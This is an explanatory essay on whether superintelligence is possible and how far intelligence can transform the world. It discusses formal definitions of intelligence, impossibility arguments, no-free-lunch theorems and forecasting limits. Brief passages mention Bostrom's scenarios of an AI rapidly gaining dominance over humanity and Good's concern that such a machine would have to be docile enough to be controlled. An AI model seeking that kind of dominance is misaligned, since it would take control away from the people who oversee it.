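# Whether intelligence has limited power to transform the world

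## What the question is

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much a mind far more capable than ours could do. Some expect it to cure most diseases and remake the economy within a few years of its arrival. Others expect it to matter about as much as the internet or the smartphone, with effects that come slowly enough for societies to adapt. A few doubt that such a mind can exist. The answer affects how governments and companies should prepare. Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that an AI able to take control before anyone could react calls for a very different approach from one whose abilities grow over decades and never get far past the human level.

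### Three questions

The dispute mixes three separate questions. Is it possible to build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans on virtually all cognitive tasks? How much more would it achieve than people already can? How fast would the results come?

If engineers build a superintelligence and ask it to cure a cancer, whether it succeeds depends on what has been preventing a cure. If researchers lacked an idea, more intelligence could help a great deal. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of CRISPR. Biologists had known of this bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but another 25 years passed before anyone realised that it could be used to edit genes. If nobody has yet measured what matters, however, more intelligence may get nothing more out of the existing data. Research also takes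 time, because cells and animals live at a fixed pace, trials on people often take years, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Amodei is optimistic about AI and medicine, but he accepts that developing a cancer cure may take some minimum time that added intelligence could not shorten.

So a person can consistently hold that superintelligence is possible, that it would cure the disease, and that patients would wait decades for the treatment. A person can also consistently hold that AI might never become superintelligent but could still change a great deal by becoming cheap. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends continue. At a fourfold fall each year, a job that needs a billion dollars of computing today would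 cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years, even if the most advanced AI gained no new abilities.

The question of speed also has two parts, how fast an AI could become superhuman and how fast it could then change the world. Sotala addresses the first, asking how easily, in time and resources, an AI could acquire superhuman capability. Amodei addresses the second, assuming a highly capable AI and asking what happens in the five to ten years afterwards. The two speeds could differ widely, since an AI could reach superhuman capability overnight and then have to wait years for a laboratory.

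Amodei borrows an idea from economics to think about how much intelligence can achieve. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help. Similarly, the returns to intelligence are how much more people or machines can achieve with each added unit of it if everything else stays fixed. Where the returns are low, some other input is the bottleneck, which means it is scarce or slow enough to limit the whole result.

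### Two definitions of intelligence

Broadly, intelligence is the ability to learn, predict and choose well across many kinds of task. Researchers have tried to define this precisely in two different ways, and the choice between them affects what "more intelligent" can mean.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from definitions that psychologists had given and distilled them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula. An agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program, sends actions to an environment. The environment returns observations and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The total reward in any environment can never exceed 1. The agent's score is its expected reward summed over every environment that a computer could in principle describe,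 with simpler environments weighted more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

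Some weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits all four numbers and gives 58. *Universal Intelligence* treats this preference for simplicity as part of being intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force because the weights determine how agents rank. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking can also change with the reference computer used to run the descriptions, though they expect the effect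 to be minor for highly capable agents.

The score favours doing well across many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, excelled in one fairly complex environment but could do nothing in the others, so its score is very low. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well humans would score, because much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. They allow that some learning algorithms might compare quite well with us.

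This way of measuring intelligence has a theoretical maximum, which would be reached by an agent Hutter called AIXI. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler hypotheses more credence. After each observation, it updates those credences by the rules of probability. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher, because the score measures the same average that AIXI maximises.

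No computer can run AIXI. Its starting credences cannot be computed, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that produces a given result. Even if they were known, working through all the hypotheses and futures would be infeasible. Programs can approximate AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues note that some approximations are guaranteed to improve with more computing. But in the brute-force versions, the computing required grows very rapidly with each equal step in intelligence.

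AIXI is also not all-powerful. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks you "Yes or No?" about each in turn. "Yes" wins the note every time until the thirteenth, when it gets you shot. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, and a perfect reasoner with no hint of the gun would have given it too. Even an agent of maximum intelligence can therefore fail, and the existence of a maximum doesn't show how far below it humans are.

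In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over some range of tasks, after allowing for what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. He objects to measuring performance instead because skill, though a product of intelligence, can also be produced by a developer who builds in knowledge of the task or supplies unlimited training data. Under his definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they didn't know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

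Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale of the kind that Legg and Hutter propose. He takes human minds to be general only in the limited sense that human bodies are. Our bodies can climb Everest and play basketball, though they didn't evolve to do either, but they could not survive for long on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding short routes between a handful of points on a map, but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked for the longest route. Chollet therefore holds that intelligence must be defined relative to a stated range of tasks, and that the only range we can usefully assess at present is the one that matters to humans. In the 2019 paper he saw no reason in principle why human efficiency should be an upper limit, though in 2026 he suggested that efficiency has a ceiling and that gains become marginal near it.

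The same machine can count as intelligent under one definition but not the other. A system that has absorbed much of the internet and now proves theorems performs very well, but it may have needed far more experience than a mathematician does. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions, finds that those based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's, when tested with his abstract puzzles, can become so narrow that it measures a knack for those puzzles. Performance seems more relevant to what AI could do to the world, since a cure works just as well if the machine that found it learned inefficiently. Efficiency matters where experience is scarce, as it is in much of medicine.

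### AGI, superintelligence and power

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, define two levels of AI, using the Legg-Hutter score as a loose guide. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that humans care about. A program that excels in a single field, such as the Go player AlphaGo, does not qualify as superintelligence, and an AI that matched experts in every field without surpassing them would fall between the two levels.

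They also set a concrete bar for superintelligence. It would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole specialised research field, who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. It would also take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could first build a superintelligence and have it do the work.

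This standard is more demanding than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier definition, quoted by Sotala, which requires only an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom distinguishes three forms: a mind that thinks faster than ours, a collective of many smaller minds, and a mind of better quality. If the DeepMind standard is applied to every kind of task, someone who thinks that drug trials cannot go faster, however clever the people running them, would have to conclude that superintelligence is impossible, even though their objection is about trials. Confining the definition to cognitive tasks avoids this problem.

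Power is the ability to change one's surroundings. It depends on intelligence but also on tools, resources and permission. The same AI has little power on a sealed computer and a good deal more with a bank account, a laboratory and staff who follow its instructions. The phrase "achieve goals" in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence can obscure the difference between intelligence and power, but their score compares agents in the same set of environments, while real agents start from different positions.

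The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of their case on this distinction. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they argue that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside those systems, and should lie there, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Genewein and colleagues agree that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", but add that the known limits of physics and logic are of little help in predicting whether it could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. Intelligence may be a means of getting money, tools and permission, and a large part of the dispute is about how reliable a means it is.

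### Where the dispute came from

The statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In the best-known passage, which the novelist Vernor Vinge reproduces in *Technological Singularity*, Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought such a machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, and wrote that human survival depended on building one early.

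Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) develops scenarios in which an AI rapidly gains a dominant position over humanity. Sotala contrasts these with the view of critics who argue that extra intelligence brings little because the world is unpredictable, and past some point looking further ahead takes exponentially more effort. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that this does not show that humans are anywhere near them.

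For decades both sides argued about machines that did not exist, but in 2026 they had real examples to examine. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, recalls that OpenAI announced that its models were good at grade-school mathematics and, only three years later, that they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Meanwhile, most people's jobs and daily routines looked much as they had before.

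Observers drew opposite lessons. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years earlier even sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI solved such problems, and he has no patience with people who now pick a later sign. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, unreservedly calls the results an achievement, but stresses that humans supplied both the problems and the history of earlier work on them, and questions the leap to "solving physics" or curing cancer. Mukunda cautions against extending the trend because knowledge gets harder to add to as it accumulates. The mathematician Lin Lin (2026), in *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, writes that to a mathematician superintelligence looks closer than ever, while many experimental scientists feel very differently. This difference is roughly what one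 would expect, since a proof needs no laboratory. The theorems are strong evidence about what machines can work out by thinking, but much weaker evidence about how far or how fast thinking changes anything else.

Public argument has often stayed with Good's scenario. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, complains that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco turns on whether recursive self-improvement, AI systems doing the research that makes the next ones better, is near, and doubts that this is the right thing to discuss. The journalist Derek Thompson describes two camps, one that sees AI as a normal technology and one that expects superintelligence to transform society. Keeping the three questions apart gives four positions:

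- Superintelligence is impossible, or the idea of it is confused, and there is nothing further to ask about its effects.
- Machines may surpass us, but intelligence stops paying near the best human level, because much of what we still get wrong is irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no reasoner could remove with the information available.
- Intelligence is one input among many, and even a very great mind would have to wait for experiments, materials and institutions.
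- Intelligence is the decisive resource, because a capable enough mind could acquire or work around whatever else it lacked.

Amodei thinks it is false that a superior intelligence would transform the world in days, and equally implausible that it would add very little. He expects its effect to vary by task and field.

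## The case that superintelligence is impossible

A proof that superintelligence is impossible would end the dispute over how much it could transform the world. The most developed attempt is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), by Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. They argue that for mathematical reasons no AI could equal human intelligence, let alone exceed it. Other writers think the idea of general intelligence is confused. Others say only that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, which doesn't rule out somebody working it out later.

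### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, made an early version of their argument about conversation. No mathematical model can capture human dialogue, they reasoned, so no program can reproduce it. An AGI would have to hold a conversation, so there can be no AGI. The book extends this reasoning to the whole brain. The computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out its steps roughly as follows:

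1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human "neurocognitive system".
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible, and superintelligence with it.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. They call a jet engine a logic system because, although it is complicated, engineers can predict what it will do from equations. The philosopher Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the book's seven marks of a complex system. Its parts come and go, and they interact differently depending on what they are. Several physical forces act on it at once. Outside energy keeps it from reaching equilibrium, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting.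 It is chaotic, so small differences at the start grow into large ones, and it is non-ergodic.

In an ergodic process, watching one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at every possible case at once. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use a gamble from Ole Peters to show how the two averages can differ. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $1,000, after 100 rounds the average is about $131,500, while the typical player has about $5.

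Machine learning fits a model to past examples. Good results on those examples guarantee good results later only if the later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing unprecedented situations.

This may be right about guarantees, but a method without a guarantee can still work, and people have no guarantee either. The gamble is non-ergodic but easy to analyse, as the arithmetic above shows. Landgrebe and Smith accept that it is far simpler than a real complex system. Non-ergodicity alone therefore doesn't prevent modelling, and their case has to rest on the other features too.

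A common objection to Landgrebe and Smith's view is that the brain is a physical system, and according to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. They answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a system this way requires already having its equations and starting state. For a brain, these would have to cover about 10^26 interacting particles and everything around them. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they claim that we will never obtain such a model, not that the brain's workings would be uncomputable if we knew them.

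They add that even an exact simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment. But no human brain can predict one either, and an exact simulation of a person would presumably be as intelligent as the person.

### Coping and emulation

Simon finds two arguments in Landgrebe and Smith's work. Both depend on the notion of an "adequate and synoptic" model, meaning roughly one that predicts a system accurately enough to engineer or imitate it for the purpose at hand. He calls one the Coping Argument:

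1. Computers cannot adequately and synoptically model some complex systems.
2. We cope with the world.
3. If our brains are computers, we cope only if we adequately and synoptically model some of those systems, namely the ones around us.
4. So our brains are not computers.

The Emulation Argument starts from the same premise but applies it to the brain itself:

1. Computers cannot adequately and synoptically model some complex systems.
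2. Our brains are systems of this kind.
3. If nobody can model our brains in this way, nobody can emulate them on a computer faithfully enough.
4. If nobody can emulate them faithfully enough, they are not computers.
5. So our brains are not computers.

These conclusions are about brains, but Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, also states the arguments in terms of AGI. In that version, AGI is possible only if computers can adequately model either the complex systems around us or the one in our heads, and they can do neither.

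Simon replies that "cope" is ambiguous in the Coping Argument, and that one of the premises fails whichever meaning we choose. Nobody can say whether it will rain on your street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so we pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and people elect con men by mistake. If coping means doing as well as someone with an excellent model of the weather or the market, we don't cope. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, we do, but computers can follow rules of thumb too.

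Landgrebe and Smith deny that the Coping Argument is theirs and agree that it is flawed as Simon states it. But their 2026 paper still contains something close to it, since they define intelligence there as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. Simon's question about how well humans do this still applies.

Simon objects to the Emulation Argument by distinguishing copying a particular thing from making another thing of the same kind. Forecasters cannot predict exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes do. Similarly, it may be impossible to build a program that would make every choice you would make, but possible to build one as intelligent as people. He compares this to the SP-1200, a 1980s machine that people made music with even though it could not reproduce all the fine timing of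 a human drummer.

Simon grants the shared first premise for the sake of argument, though he has doubts about it. Astronomers have no exact general solution for the motion of three or more bodies under gravity, but NASA changed the path of an asteroid 160 metres wide from seven million miles away. So good approximations are sometimes available, while Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires them to be unavailable in principle for a wide range of cases. Simon claims only that these arguments leave open whether AGI is possible.

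### What kind of impossibility

Rapaport questions the word "cannot", which could mean that we have no mathematical method for modelling complex systems now, or that there could never be one. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the stronger claim, and they compare it to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that the existence of such a program would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind. Their evidence is that existing methods fail and that eminent physicists believe no better ones will come.

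Smith seemed to allow that the barriers could be overcome. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), he said this would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

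By 2026 Landgrebe and Smith were stating their argument in terms of what the human mind can create, alone or with learning algorithms that humans have designed. Their claim that superintelligence is impossible therefore depends on a forecast about future mathematics, and that forecast seems less secure now that AI systems are proving major theorems.

Rapaport also doubts that an AGI would need such complete models. All models leave things out, including the ones in our heads, and we would be overwhelmed if they didn't. A self-driving car has to be at least as safe as a human driver, which is a much lower standard than mathematical proof of safety. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They accept that partial models can be useful, and give the example of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce mostly correct syntax. But they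 deny that any model could capture the brain's behaviour as a whole.

### Must a machine model a brain to match it?

The argument fails if there is another way to achieve the same abilities. Rapaport compares it to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

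Chess programs beat every human player without imitating a grandmaster's brain. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that chess has fixed rules, which should make it well suited to computers. Conversation is a better test because they chose it. Rapaport quotes their book as saying that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. In 2023 he thought ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. Its developers had trained it on text without modelling anyone's brain.

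So a machine can match people at many tasks without a model of the brain. Other tasks may require something brain-like, but that would need a separate argument. The obvious one is that only a brain can handle an unpredictable world, which leads back to the Coping Argument. Rapaport also remarks that an AGI that failed to understand puns might still rule the world, so falling short of us in some ways might not make a machine harmless.

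### Is general intelligence a confusion?

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist by training, lists the technology writer Kevin Kelly's objections to the idea of superintelligence in a 2017 essay now on his site The Intrinsic Perspective. Kelly's main objection is that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale on which a machine could rank above us and "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He adds that human minds are not general-purpose and that AI minds won't be either. His remaining objections are that emulating human thought will be costly, that the dimensions of intelligence are not infinite, and that intelligence is only one factor in progress. These bear more on what a superintelligence could do than on whether one could exist.

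Superintelligence doesn't require a single ladder of intelligence, though Kelly may be right that there isn't one. If one cook makes better soup, bread and cakes than another, we can call her the better cook without deciding how much soup is worth a cake. Similarly, a machine that outperformed expert teams on virtually every cognitive task would meet the definition of superintelligence however many dimensions intelligence has. Without a ladder, it is harder to rank a machine that is far ahead of us at some things and behind at others.

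Hoel argues that no machine could be better than every other mind at everything. He takes the "no free lunch" theorems to illustrate a broader principle that getting better at some problems means getting worse at others. If that holds for intelligence, there will always be many kinds of mind, each suited to its own niche, and no superintelligence.

### What the theorem proves

The computer scientist David Wolpert proved the best-known versions of the theorem. The one for learning concerns algorithms that see some examples and must predict the rest. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes it as an equality:

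E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

Here d is the data seen so far, A and B are any two learning algorithms, and Φ is the expected error on cases outside that data. The equality holds under common ways of counting errors if every possible rule connecting questions to answers is equally likely. For yes-or-no questions, every algorithm then averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases.

Suppose that a lamp is either on or off each night, and that it has been on for two nights. Ann predicts that it will be on for the next two nights as well. Ben predicts that it will be off for both. There are four possible outcomes:

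| Nights three and four | Ann's correct predictions | Ben's correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| On, on | 2 | 0 |
| On, off | 1 | 1 |
| Off, on | 1 | 1 |
| Off, off | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 |

If all four outcomes are equally likely, Ann's method is no better than Ben's, and no cleverer method would help. But suppose lamps tend to stay as they are, so that "on, on" has a probability of 70% and the other outcomes 10% each. Then Ann's predictions are right 80% of the time and Ben's 20%.

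Wolpert stresses that an algorithm does well when it fits the distribution of problems it meets, and that showing this distribution is uneven doesn't tell us which algorithm fits it. If "off, off" had the 70% probability instead, Ben would win by the same margin.

The no-free-lunch theorem for search problems, such as finding the shortest route, has a similarly strict condition. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which option has which value in any problem in the set gives another problem in the set. Shuffling the lengths of all possible routes on a map would usually produce a combination of lengths that no real map could have. They conclude that the kinds of problem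 people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

An average over all possible problems is a poor guide to the real world because nearly all of those problems are noise. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of bits. By the bound they cite, at most about one in a million strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string. Real datasets, by contrast, can be compressed a great deal.

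They also tested whether one kind of learner can exploit this shared structure in very different fields. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to image-recognition networks. The networks generalised well even though the tables had no spatial structure. Language models also preferred simple number sequences, even before any training.

A preference for simplicity can therefore be useful almost everywhere. *Universal Intelligence* builds the same preference into its score, and *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that if simpler problems are more likely, some algorithms are better than others overall. Wolpert objects that such work just assumes a particular distribution. He is right that mathematics alone cannot show that the world is simple, but science faces the same difficulty. In one of his examples,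 a scientist picks whichever method has predicted held-out data best, while a rival picks whichever has predicted it worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two do equally well, yet no one would choose methods the way the rival does. If the theorem were a reason to doubt that a general AI could work, it would be an equally good reason to doubt that physics works.

### Specialists and generalists

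Hoel recognises that the theorem covers every possible problem, however unlikely, so he bases his argument on the broader principle. He asks us to imagine a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than anything now living there. It would have to withstand more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than any bacterium and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature, but evolution could never produce it. He thinks the same is true of a mind that plays perfect Go, writes funny stories, bluffs at poker and factors huge numbers.

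This is a good argument against a mind that is perfect at everything, but a superintelligence need only be better than people, and people may be far from the point where every gain requires a sacrifice. One reader replied to Hoel that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, whatever the theorem implies. The reader added that machines can be very fast by human standards even though nothing can travel faster than light. Software, unlike animals, can also load a different specialist for each task. Hoel has since added a note conceding that single AI agents now do well at many tasks. He expects to see "human-equivalent" general AI in his lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

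*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), co-written by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, makes a different case for specialized AI. It argues that humans seem general only because we don't notice what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is not good at chess by computer standards. The paper also argues that a system with a fixed amount of energy does better by concentrating on a few tasks than on infinitely many. It therefore recommends using different AIs for different tasks, such as one to predict protein structures and another to fold laundry.

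Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both sides can be right, since they mean different things by "general", and neither claims that machines cannot surpass us. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also learn useful tasks that we cannot do. Many people would call that superintelligence. Although they argue against generalists, they allow that a single system might match a protein specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right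 one. Their argument is about how to design a very capable AI, and it sets no limit on how capable the AI could be.

### Not knowing how to build it

In September 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport called superintelligence a fairy tale, but his argument is weaker than that label. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that we have no idea how to create superintelligent machines and don't even know whether they are possible. If they are, he thinks they are many key innovations away, and that making LLMs larger won't be nearly enough. He says that people who hope AI systems will work out the rest by improving themselves are avoiding the technical details.

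Someone who says we don't know whether superintelligence is possible disagrees with Landgrebe and Smith, who say they do know. Newport's doubts are mainly about method. He points out that some of the most impressive AI systems, including those that predict protein shapes, have little to do with LLMs. A person could accept everything he says about LLMs and still expect another approach to succeed. His argument counts against confident claims that superintelligence is only a few years away, because it's hard to predict when unknown innovations will come. But engineers have built things before anyone fully understood them, so the lack of a theory is weak evidence that something can't be done.

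### What each argument predicts

If Newport is right, making LLMs larger should stop producing big gains well before they surpass experts at most things, and further progress should depend on new ideas. This will be hard to test cleanly because companies rarely change only a model's size. A superintelligence built by some means other than enlarging LLMs would not prove him wrong.

If the arguments against generality are right, improving an AI at some tasks will make it worse at others, and specialists will stay ahead. Hoel cited the difficulty of getting a network trained for one task to do another, which was a fair description of AI in 2017. But since then, as Goldblum and colleagues describe, a single type of network has taken over tasks that had each needed its own system. Goldfeder and colleagues predict more narrowly that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry will lose to the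 specialists unless it has specialised parts of its own. That could well be true, but it would not stop a company from combining the specialists.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that on tests with constantly renewed material, machines will fail to handle sequences of text absent from their training data. They don't accept today's high scores as evidence against this prediction, because models may have already seen the answers. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad tests don't show machines lack the ability being tested.

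Taken literally, Landgrebe and Smith's prediction has already done badly. AI systems have proved major theorems that nobody had proved before, so the finished proofs could not have been in their training data. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules and that their argument concerns open-ended situations. A fairer test might be months of unscripted work among people whose plans keep changing. If machines kept failing at that while improving at everything with fixed rules, Landgrebe and Smith's view would look much stronger. But they are also confident that developers would learn to game any test of this kind of reliability, so it is unclear what success they would accept.

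## The case that intelligence stops paying near the best human level

Even if a superintelligence can exist, it might not achieve much that people can't. A machine could beat teams of experts at one task after another, but only by small margins, because the experts were already close to the best possible result. If this were true of every task, superintelligence would be impossible, since by definition it far exceeds human ability. People who hold this view make exceptions, usually for chess, mathematics or programming, and apply it to most of the other tasks that matter.

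### A ball that can only get rounder

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, argued in March 2026 that it has an upper limit. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote, in a statement that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where any further improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He said it is a mistake to treat intelligence as something like height and so think a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000.

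The ratio is between experience and skill. No learner can learn more from its experience than the experience contains, just as no boiler can produce more heat than its fuel holds. If a boiler already turns 90% of the fuel's energy into heat, a perfect one would produce only 11% more heat from the same fuel. Similarly, if people already learn most of what their experience contains, a perfect learner with the same experience would be only slightly ahead.

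Chollet concedes that smart people are not quite at the limit. He also expects machines to have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell takes the ideal learner to be one like AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, so nobody can measure how close people are to that limit. Towell cites human scores of about 85% on ARC, Chollet's set of abstract puzzles, as real evidence for Chollet's view. But nobody can score more than 100%, so people would look close to the top of such a test even if a better mind could solve far harder puzzles.

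Towell agrees that an IQ of 10,000 is meaningless. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single linear quantity. But Towell objects that people are near the optimum only for the kinds of problem their ancestors faced. Towell bases this objection on the no-free-lunch theorem, which supports it less than Towell thinks, because the theorem averages over problems that are nearly all noise.

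Towell's objection about tools is better. People can consider only about seven items at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time, and will miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. Towell's example is protein folding. A protein's shape depends on how its many building blocks affect one another, and scientists with supercomputers failed to solve the problem for decades before the AI system AlphaFold did.

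Chollet's claim is testable only if it compares AI with people whose tools are much simpler than the AI. He could answer that people built AlphaFold, so it is one more external tool. But if everything an AI does counts as something people can do with tools, no machine could ever surpass people.

### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people working with AI, which raises the same difficulty. But they also make a testable claim, that AI can far outperform people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Chess is one, because it rewards fast calculation and people are slow. Most work doesn't reward such speed, and where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people stay in charge of the rest.

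In many other areas, Narayanan and Kapoor think, most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the events themselves, and "human performance is essentially near that limit". They make two predictions:

- AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They hold this particularly for teams of people, and especially for teams with simple automated tools.
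- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

A little algebra shows what it means to be near the limit. A common way to score a forecast is to count the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and then square the difference between that number and the forecast. Lower scores are better. Suppose the event has probability p and the forecaster says q. With probability p it happens, and the squared error is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the squared error is q². The expected squared error is therefore

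p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can affect only the last term, which disappears when q equals p. The other term, p(1 − p), is the irreducible error. If p is 0.7, three forecasters might do as follows:

| Forecast | Irreducible error | Avoidable error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

If the best possible forecast for an event is 0.7, someone with no idea what will happen might say 0.5, for an expected Brier score (average squared error) of 0.25. A forecaster who says 0.6 lowers that to 0.22, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. A perfect reasoner could lower it by only another 0.01. If most important tasks are like this, a superintelligence would have very little left to gain.

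A small gain in accuracy can still be valuable. A contract that pays $1 if the event happens might sell for 60 cents because most traders believe the 0.6 forecast. A trader who knows the true probability is 0.7 would make an average profit of 10 cents per contract, or about 17% of the price. If that trader finds similar mistakes in hundreds of markets, the profits could be very large.

### The floor depends on the information

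The formula sets a floor for anyone with the same information, but a forecaster who learns something new may face a lower one.

Suppose 70% of patients with a certain set of test results recover. Anyone who knows only the results has an irreducible error of 0.21. Now suppose a nurse who talks to the patients can sort them into two equal-sized groups, one in which 95% recover and one in which 45% do. The overall recovery rate is still 70%, but the irreducible error falls to the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.15. Moving the forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 removed 0.01 of error, and talking to the patients removes about another 0.06.

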